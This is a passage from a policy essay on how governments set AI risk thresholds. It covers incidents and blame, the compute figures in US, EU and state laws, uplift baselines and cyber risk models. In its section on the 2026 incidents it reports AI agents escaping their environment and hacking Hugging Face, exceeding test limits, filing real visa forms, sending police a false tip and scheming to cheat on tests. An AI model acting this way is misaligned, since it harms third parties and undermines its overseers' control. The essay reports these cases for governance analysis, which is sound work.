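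That reading could be wrong in either direction. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might watch chips and data centres closely and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. DeepSeek wasn't hiding its model, so a secret project might be even harder to notice.

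The article gives several reasons to expect more errors. Progress may come in sudden bursts, many laboratories may contribute to it, and a state that fears sabotage may spread false information to look less advanced. Each side may strike early because it expects the other to. The article also expresses doubt that governments could tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones accurately and in time, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope.

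It doesn't estimate how often they would be wrong, which depends heavily on how rare real bids for dominance are. Suppose a government watches 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are real bids and 980 are harmless. If its analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the real bids and 5% of the harmless projects, they will catch 18 real bids but also raise 49 false alarms, so 73% of the alarms will be false.

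| Real bids among 1,000 projects | Real bids that raise an alarm | Harmless projects that raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | About 50 | 85% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 45 | About 48 | 51% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | About 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | About 20 | 196 | 91% |

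These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real mistake. An official who hears that the system catches 90% of real bids may think an alarm means a 90% chance of danger. In the first row the chance is only 27%, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so the government should wait for more evidence. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance to about 87%, but one based on the same chip purchases as the first would add almost nothing.

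### The fear of being blamed

The last row of the table describes a system that almost never misses a real bid but raises nearly 200 false alarms. An official might choose it anyway, because a missed danger could end their career. Blame avoidance, the effort to escape personal blame for a bad outcome, can change a threshold even when the official knows the true odds.

Under the earlier rule, a government with C = 20, L = 100 and s = 0.5 should act when q is above 0.4. Suppose the official in charge also expects a personal loss of 50 if disaster follows inaction, but none if it follows a failed attempt at prevention. The official's threshold is then 20/(50 + 50), or 0.2. Once q is above 0.4, the official would take even a measure with no chance of working, because it protects them from the personal loss, while a government that cared only about the country would never take it.

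Fear of blame can also raise a threshold. If the official fears only a personal loss of 25 for acting against a danger that wasn't real, the threshold rises to 0.6. Whether blame raises or lowers the threshold probably depends on which mistakes the public can see. If a regulator blocks a model, nobody can easily show that it would have been safe, whereas a disaster after approval is obvious. That favours strict domestic thresholds. But voters may also blame a government for letting a rival get ahead, which favours loose ones.

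This is an inference from indirect evidence. Kahneman and Renshon note that people anticipate regret, and that betrayal by an opponent they trusted causes an especially severe form of it. They also point out that fighting on in a losing war may leave leaders no worse off personally, even when it harms their country. Sheffer and colleagues found no clear effect of accountability in their experiment, but it used a questionnaire, so participants' careers weren't at risk.

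If experts can't agree whether AI caused a disaster, the official who approved the model can blame something else, so regulators may feel less pressure to be cautious. Better tracing of who or what caused a disaster might therefore make regulators at home more cautious. It might also make their government more tolerant of AI capabilities abroad, because it could punish their misuse.

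## Which incidents move the line?

One vivid incident can change what a government tolerates more than years of statistics do. The reasons lie partly in how people judge risk and partly in politics. Officials focus on an incident only for a while, and they are more likely to change a rule if someone is already pressing for the change and has a draft ready.

### Why one event can outweigh the statistics

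In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman described availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to lists of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. When 99 of them were asked whether they had heard more women's or men's names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Officials may make the same mistake with AI, since they will remember the agent that broke into a company and not the millions of runs where nothing happened.

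An accident can also matter because of what it seems to predict. The American psychologist Paul Slovic explained in "Perception of Risk" (1987) that the public's sense of risk depends heavily on dread, which includes a feeling of having no control and the potential for catastrophe. It also depends on how new and poorly understood a hazard seems. When researchers asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first. Experts, whose judgements followed expected deaths much more closely, ranked it 20th.

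Slovic argued that an accident in a poorly understood system has a high signal value, meaning that people take it as a warning of worse to come. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people already understand how trains crash. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody but led to much stricter and costlier regulation. AI agents that act without instructions would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, although Slovic's data long predate them.

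Reacting strongly to a signal isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose officials are 99% sure that a laboratory contains its agents well, which would mean one escape every 1,000 months on average. They give a 1% chance to poor containment, which would mean one escape every 10 months. If an agent escapes this month, the chance that containment is poor becomes

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = about 50%

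One escape has moved the estimate from 1% to 50%. If newspapers then cover that escape for three more weeks, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the coverage adds no new evidence. An official whose estimate keeps rising with the coverage is responding to availability, meaning how easily the escape comes to mind.

Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, argue that officials have a more general negativity bias, so bad news influences them more than equally important good news. In a well-known book on the uses of history in foreign policy, they counted 105 historical parallels that decision-makers had drawn, of which 87 cited a failure to avoid and only 18 a success to copy. A study they cite found that American security policy since 1945 changed substantially only after disasters in intelligence, deterrence or war. They also describe an experiment that asked people how many lives a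 murderer would have to save, risking his own each time, to earn forgiveness, and the median answer was 25.

Johnson and Tierney doubt that calculation can explain this pattern, because the archives contain little or no evidence of leaders deliberately giving bad news extra weight. But an official who weighs the evidence carefully can also be slow to regain confidence after a failure. In the invented laboratory, it would take about 44 months without an escape for the chance of poor containment to fall back to 1%, because when failures are rare, each one is far more informative than a month without one. The count of parallels is also weaker evidence than it seems, since it comes from a single book that is partly about the misuse of history.

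### Why most incidents change nothing

Psychology explains why an incident alarms people, but many alarming incidents don't change the rules. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. After such an event, officials will briefly consider changes they would normally ignore.

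Birkland found that the policy response to a disaster depended on whether organised groups were ready to use the event. After each American earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better policy. Hurricanes did comparable damage but had no similar community pressing for change, and they led to less debate about prevention.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows why it helps to have a proposal ready. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups mobilised, lawmakers already had bills to work from, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. It made spillers pay more and required new tankers to have double hulls.

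Like prospect theory, this account is easier to apply after an incident than before one. A fair test would require listing the advocates and drafts beforehand.

### Fukushima and the anthrax letters

Every government with nuclear power saw three reactors melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami struck it on 11 March 2011.

| Country | What its government did |
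| --- | --- |
| Germany | Took its oldest reactors offline within days, then legislated to close all the others by the end of 2022 |
| Switzerland | Decided in May 2011 not to replace its reactors |
| China | Suspended approvals of new reactors in March 2011 and resumed them in October 2012 |
| France | Kept its reactors and required extra emergency equipment |
| United Kingdom | Reviewed safety, kept its reactors and continued to plan new ones |
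| United States | Licensed new reactors in February 2012 and ordered safety upgrades at existing ones a month later |

Germany's reaction to Fukushima was not based on new evidence about German reactors. In May 2011 its Reactor Safety Commission reported that they were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. Chancellor Angela Merkel told parliament in June that the accident had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. That was a reasonable response, but British and French leaders had the same information about the accident and reacted differently.

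The cost of giving up nuclear power explains some of the difference. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany less than a quarter, so a phase-out would have cost France far more. But Britain kept nuclear power even though it depended on it slightly less than Germany did.

Politics explains more. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, a strong Green party and a plan for a phase-out, which an earlier government had made law in 2002. Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, by an average of 12 years, so closing them early meant returning to a familiar policy. On 27 March 2011 her party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years, and the state soon had Germany's first Green premier. On 30 June parliament voted for the phase-out by 513 to 79. The threshold held for more than a decade, although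 an energy crisis delayed the last closures until April 2023.

The United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after far fewer deaths. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Until then, American laboratories had to register if they shipped or received certain pathogens, but not if they only kept them.

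On 26 October 2001 the Patriot Act made it a crime to possess biological agents without a peaceful purpose, and barred several groups of people from handling them. In June 2002 the Bioterrorism Act required laboratories to register the pathogens they held and required security checks on everyone with access. These laws moved the US threshold from transfer to possession, as a government might if it doubted that it could trace and punish the next attack. But the anthrax letters came only a week after the attacks of 11 September, so nobody can tell how much the letters alone would have changed the law.

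The new rules addressed the risk that an outsider might obtain a pathogen. The FBI later concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, he kept working with anthrax for several years under the rules that his attack had prompted. Regulators did not require laboratories to keep assessing the reliability of staff who handled the most dangerous agents until 2012.

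### How thresholds drift between incidents

A threshold can also move gradually, without a dramatic event. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues published seven experiments in *Science* on what people do when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the first, people saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People did this even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money to stay consistent.

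In one experiment, participants judged 800 computer-generated faces, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In another, people reviewed 240 research proposals and rejected more innocuous ones as unethical ones became scarcer. Johnson and Tierney describe a similar pattern in foreign policy. In 2009, almost two decades after the Soviet collapse, 69% of surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the world was at least as dangerous for the United States as it had been during the Cold War.

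The process also works in reverse. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became stricter about which dots they called blue. If regulators judge AI incidents this way, each incident would seem less serious as incidents became more common.

Suppose one regulator investigates every incident that scores above 6 out of 10 for severity, while another investigates those that score at least 2 points above the recent average. When the average is 4, their thresholds are almost the same. If models become safer and the average falls to 2, the second regulator will investigate an incident that scores 5. If AI agents become more common and the average rises to 6, it will ignore one that scores 7.

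Repeated escapes from disaster can raise a threshold for another reason. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept damage to rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They noticed the damage on several flights, but took each shuttle's safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

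Unlike Levari's volunteers, NASA's managers had careers and budgets at stake. Both cases still suggest that a regulator who wants a stable threshold should write down what counts as an incident before the number of incidents changes. For AI in 2026, the more likely danger seems to be that officials will get used to incidents, because companies have been disclosing more of them.

### The AI incidents of 2026

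In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that members of Congress had quickly responded with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

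Lawmakers already had other drafts. A House bill from 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aimed to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House preferred to work with companies on confidential safety measures, and that some lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

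On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model that had already caused concern in Washington, had exceeded the limits of one of the institute's hacking exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was then standard in such tests. The institute has since changed that practice, which required no new law.

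On 3 September, five state legislators called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". They had sponsored what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, in New York, Illinois and California. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Much as Slovic would expect, the legislators treat the incidents as evidence that researchers may be unable to control more powerful systems.

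The legislators asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify, but they did not announce a new legal limit. They said the framework should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Stricter rules also faced organised resistance. Axios reports that Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

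Senators were also working on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The strongest federal reaction followed on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites during testing and internal use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In July, another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised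 the delay.

The leaders of the White House's newly created Super Intelligence Force, which was set up to oversee advanced AI, declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Their statement, quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), insisted that the process "is not optional". They did not explain how they would enforce it or what penalties companies would face. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) describes this as the task force's first "action", prompted by the visa applications.

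Within about a week, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force had adopted its charter and told Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near-misses, which could help officials avoid NASA's mistake.

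The agencies' guidance lowered the threshold for reporting, but it is voluntary. The task force did not name any capability that developers may no longer build or release. In mid-November, lawmakers in Congress were still forming a bipartisan caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

The size of the harm doesn't explain why the October disclosure had more effect than earlier ones. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The company has an interest in saying so, but the known facts broadly support it, since a visa form that nobody processed did less damage than a break-in at Hugging Face.

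Two other differences probably mattered. The government itself was among those affected, and it now had a task force that could respond. The task force fits Birkland's account well. But these differences appeared together, and the earlier incidents may also have worn down officials' patience, so we can't separate the explanations from one case alone.

The reporting rule could also discourage candour. Hoefer points out that engineers can use a detailed report to prevent the next failure, but prosecutors and plaintiffs can also use it to learn what the company knew and when. The task force may have recognised this. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, but this is a software company's news item and needs confirmation.

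### Will only a crisis bring global rules?

If modest incidents produce modest national rules, binding international rules may require something much worse, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They see little chance of agreement in normal times because the United States has no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, China cannot accept outside inspection of its models, and middle powers care more about access to AI than about restricting it. A crisis could make inaction worse for these governments than cooperation.

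Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, governments adopted conventions on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and helping one another respond. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on both subjects. Governments also relied on existing regulators to introduce stricter capital rules for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

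Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the outcome of a crisis depends on how leaders describe it, who has recognised authority to act, whether institutions can carry out decisions, and whether the main players' incentives align. They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, with agreed red lines, and to build shutdown procedures and private diplomatic channels. Some agreements would be modular, so governments could adopt the parts that suited the event.

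The evidence that crises create opportunities is stronger than the evidence that only crises do. The paper's three detailed cases are the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. All three are crises, so they can't show how often governments agree without one. Governments sometimes do, as when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. That was probably easier than limiting AI, because neither superpower was giving up something it already relied on.

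The main objection is that people who write rules in a crisis tend to write them for the last event. The anthrax rules did little about trusted insiders. Johnson and Tierney give a much worse example from foreign policy. They say the failed American mission in Somalia in 1992–94 was a primary reason the United States was reluctant to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, governments might agree to monitor agents on networks but do nothing about biological design tools.

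Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this. They write that crises "have not reliably produced good governance" and that an unprepared world may get badly designed rules. Preparation should reduce errors made in haste. It helps less if governments draw the wrong lesson, because officials under pressure may adopt whichever draft is ready, even if it doesn't address what went wrong. Governments may also disagree about the lesson, as experts disagreed about AI's part in the Binance theft. If the United States and China blamed each other, a crisis could lower their rival thresholds and make a shared one harder to agree on.

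Governments that wait for a crisis also assume that the world will recover from the first one. If one in five crises large enough to force a treaty would also do irreparable harm, a government that waits is accepting a 20% chance of learning too late. Drafting a treaty in advance is a small burden by comparison, and it is useful whether or not it takes a crisis to get the treaty adopted. But the drafters would still have to decide how much of each dangerous capability is too much.

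## Where do the numbers and baselines in written thresholds come from?

Drafters have mostly set compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. There is much better evidence that they drew a line just above the largest models of the day, or copied a round number from an earlier text, than that they measured where danger begins.

### How 10^26 entered American law

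In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls this the first "living example" of a compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, so the cluster threshold is roughly consistent with the one for models.

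The order didn't explain why it used 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Anderljung and colleagues first posted in July 2023, includes the same figure, but only as an example of a possible threshold. They revised the paper in November, after the order, so the passage can't prove that officials copied it. They wanted to exempt models similar to those that experience had shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and to regulate models beyond that experience.

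The 2023 US executive order set its threshold just above the models of the time. OpenAI's best model was then GPT-4, and the threshold was about 4.5 times the roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives for its training. That paper calls the American figure arbitrary. The nearest thing to an official explanation comes from KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, which reports that people who drafted such rules admitted they were an imperfect way to separate the best current models from a more powerful next generation.

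California then borrowed the 10^26 figure for SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill later added a second test, that the model cost at least $100 million to train. The two thresholds were nearly equivalent. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) assumed that a leading Nvidia chip does 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or $104 million with an allowance for bugs and failed runs.

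California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws.

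| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators can add models below the line | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
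| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably 10^26, like the laws it follows | $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 |

The threshold of 10^26 operations once covered only future models, but by the time Newsom signed SB 53, it covered some current ones. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above it. By April there were two public ones, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

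None of these laws bans a model for crossing its compute threshold. In Illinois, leading developers must publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risks", such as mass casualties from an AI-assisted weapon or from a model that escapes its developer's control. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors then check whether each company has kept to its own standards. Legislators set the threshold for who has to report, and left companies to decide how much danger is too much. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue test.

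### Europe's lower figure

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In December 2023, just after negotiators agreed on the law, the European Commission explained that the capabilities of the most advanced models were not yet well enough understood. It expected the threshold to capture those models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold was set just below GPT-4, whereas American officials had earlier set theirs above it.

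Europe's threshold is also less rigid. Officials can classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out. The Commission can also update the figure, but the Act has no formula for doing so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Regulators everywhere rely on developers to report their own compute.

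Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in March 2024 that the EU would regulate far more models than it expected, because many companies could afford a training run of about $10 million. He seems to have been right. About 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP a year later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above that level by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26 FLOP.

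Some experts want to raise the European figure to 10^26. That would help only for a while, because training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

### Is the number about danger or workload?

Governments probably didn't base these figures on measured danger, since two careful governments doing so would be unlikely to differ by a factor of ten. Thresholds based on danger should also fall over time as training becomes more efficient, but most proposals would raise them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. This is a sensible way to ration inspectors' time, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

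Regulators could reasonably raise a threshold on safety grounds if they examined models trained with 10^26 operations and found them harmless. Anderljung and colleagues expected the regulated range to narrow in this way. But this requires examining models before each increase, which a legislature skips when it copies a figure from another state's law.

Fear of harm probably influenced the American threshold of 10^23 for biological models, since officials set it much lower than the general one. But no published experiment had found that danger begins at that level, and at least one existing model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it.

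Legislators have reasons to use a crude number anyway. The law firm Cravath accepts in a 2026 essay that a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies too unsure whether the law covered them. Copying another state's threshold also helps, because a developer that sells in California, New York and Illinois can prepare for similar rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to 10^26 by asking what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model that large. His objection would be strong against a ban but is weak against a duty to report, which would still let a developer build the model.

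A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 models, according to the median forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The regulator's workload would stay level even as the danger grew. Once someone had trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, every model below 10^27 would be exempt, including models far beyond those that worried Biden's officials. The Seoul companies' promises have the same weakness, because they define frontier AI relative to the most advanced models at the time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) calls such a definition a moving boundary.

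### More dangerous than what?

Capability thresholds are often based on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Uplift depends on the baseline, which is what else the person could use. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Those tools can include other companies' AI models, so the baseline rises whenever someone releases a better one.

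Suppose a novice using 2023 tools has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Suppose also that each new model adds 5 percentage points, and that a regulator treats an uplift of 10 points as intolerable.

| Model | Novice's chance of success | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over the 2023 baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second release | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
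| Third release | 25% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Tenth release | 60% | 5 points | 50 points |

The second release reaches the limit if uplift is measured against the 2023 baseline. If each release is instead compared with the previous model, none ever reaches the limit, because the baseline rises each time. By the tenth release, a novice succeeds six times as often as in 2023, even though every developer has truthfully reported an uplift of only 5 points.

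Developers can defend the moving baseline by arguing that if anyone can already download a model that gives novices a 20% chance, withholding an equally capable one protects nobody. This is a good argument about a single release, provided that the older model can't be withdrawn. Raman and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but not one whose weights it has published. They call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release by the last.

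A fixed baseline has problems too. Few volunteers in 2026 still work as people did in 2023, and ordinary search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers would struggle to assemble a proper comparison group. Once every new model exceeds the threshold, the threshold also no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the two uplift figures together and limiting the total.

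### What the Berkeley researchers recommend

Raman and colleagues would mostly compare models with non-AI sources. They consider the risk from biological, chemical and similar weapons intolerable if a model is substantially more useful for making or using them than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. By "substantially" they mean more than detectably, which is still imprecise. They give a 10% gain on one measure, such as accuracy, as an example of a detectable but not significant change.

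Raman and colleagues suggest setting the limit for models with published weights well short of human expertise, perhaps halfway. They also ask evaluators to decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. If a study finds an average uplift of 8 points, with a plausible range of 3 to 13, the average is below a 10-point limit but the top of the range is above it. They would treat that overlap as a reason to run a larger study.

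Two of Raman and colleagues' recommendations depart from what companies and governments usually do. They think some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards because users can get round them so easily, whereas the Seoul companies promised to take safeguards into account. They also think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. A government that weighs expected harm against benefits would accept almost any risk for a large enough gain. Raman and colleagues allow that kind of weighing only for risks below the intolerable level.

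One paper proposes drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because engineers can patch software faster than a country can build physical defences. The compute figures mostly lack this kind of justification. The paper also cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

### A cyber threshold with probabilities in it

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the limits that AI companies have published for hacking. Many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few have included numbers. The start-up Magic uses a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and an early OpenAI framework suggested a doubling of productivity, though the company later removed that figure.

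Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the vague words with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked variables in which each link has a probability, so new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the rest. Their case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They cite a trial in which 54% of people clicked links in messages from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing.

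A very small network might link who wrote a message, whether a filter stopped it, and whether the recipient clicked:

chance of a click = (AI share × share that gets through × 54%) + (ordinary share × share that gets through × 12%)

Suppose that 60% of AI messages and 40% of ordinary ones get through the filter, and that a government will tolerate a 15% chance of a click. These figures and the AI shares are invented.

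| Share of phishing written by AI | Filter | Chance that a message gets a click | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Ordinary | 10.3% | Tolerable |
| 50% | Ordinary | 18.6% | Intolerable |
| 50% | Stops 97.25% of all phishing | 0.9% | Tolerable |

The only change between the first two rows is that attackers use the same model more often, and this pushes the risk over the limit. A test of the model's capability would not have shown this. The filter in the last row detects phishing as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the same trial. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If someone clicks in the second case, the chance that AI wrote the message is 16.2/18.6, or 87%.

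The calculation does not determine the 15%, which Jackson and colleagues leave to society to decide. They also found no standard way to turn a model's test results into probabilities, and they warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand. Officials who used a network would at least have to state their assumptions, so critics could challenge the 60% or the 15% separately.

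### Has talk of an arms race loosened the limits?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have used the supposed race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify looser safety limits than those of the nuclear age. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and write mainly about military and other systems whose failure can kill people.

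Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to found risk analysis. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. Engineers also grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest of the four grades allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000. AI companies' frameworks instead set aims without probabilities, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

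They make a good case that the numbers are missing and that armies are using unreliable systems. They cite the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls when choosing targets, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. They are less convincing about the cause. They don't identify a government that relaxed a strict numerical limit for AI because of China. Starr himself worked during an arms race, as they stress, so a race doesn't have to loosen safety limits.

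The nuclear standard was also less strict at first than the comparison suggests. Starr's upper limit would allow 5,000 deaths a year in a country of 50 million people. In 1986 American regulators adopted a much tougher goal, that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. By then the United States had almost 30 years' experience of commercial reactors.

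The main reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that AI lacks the failure data behind such limits. Engineers know how often a valve sticks because thousands of similar valves have run for decades, whereas developers replace an AI model within months. A tester needs about 30,000 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Testers can do this for software that transcribes phone calls, if the test calls resemble real ones. The same method would require about 30,000 years without an AI catastrophe to show that the yearly chance of one is below one in 10,000.

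The reply is therefore strong for engineered pandemics and loss of control, but weak for the military uses that Khlaaf and Myers West mostly discuss, where mistakes happen often enough to be counted. A lack of data also doesn't excuse officials from making an estimate. Jackson and colleagues accept that objective datasets for intolerable AI risks don't exist yet, but point out that analysts of ship collisions and chemical accidents also use expert judgement to estimate the risk of rare disasters.

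### How China words its lines

China has published exact limits on forbidden content but only vague ones on catastrophic risk. In September 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. It proposed that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had "reached a certain threshold", but it gave no figure. A second version, issued a year later, paid more attention to loss of control and proposed grading risks at five levels according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. It gave no numbers to separate the levels. Both versions are non-binding guidance.

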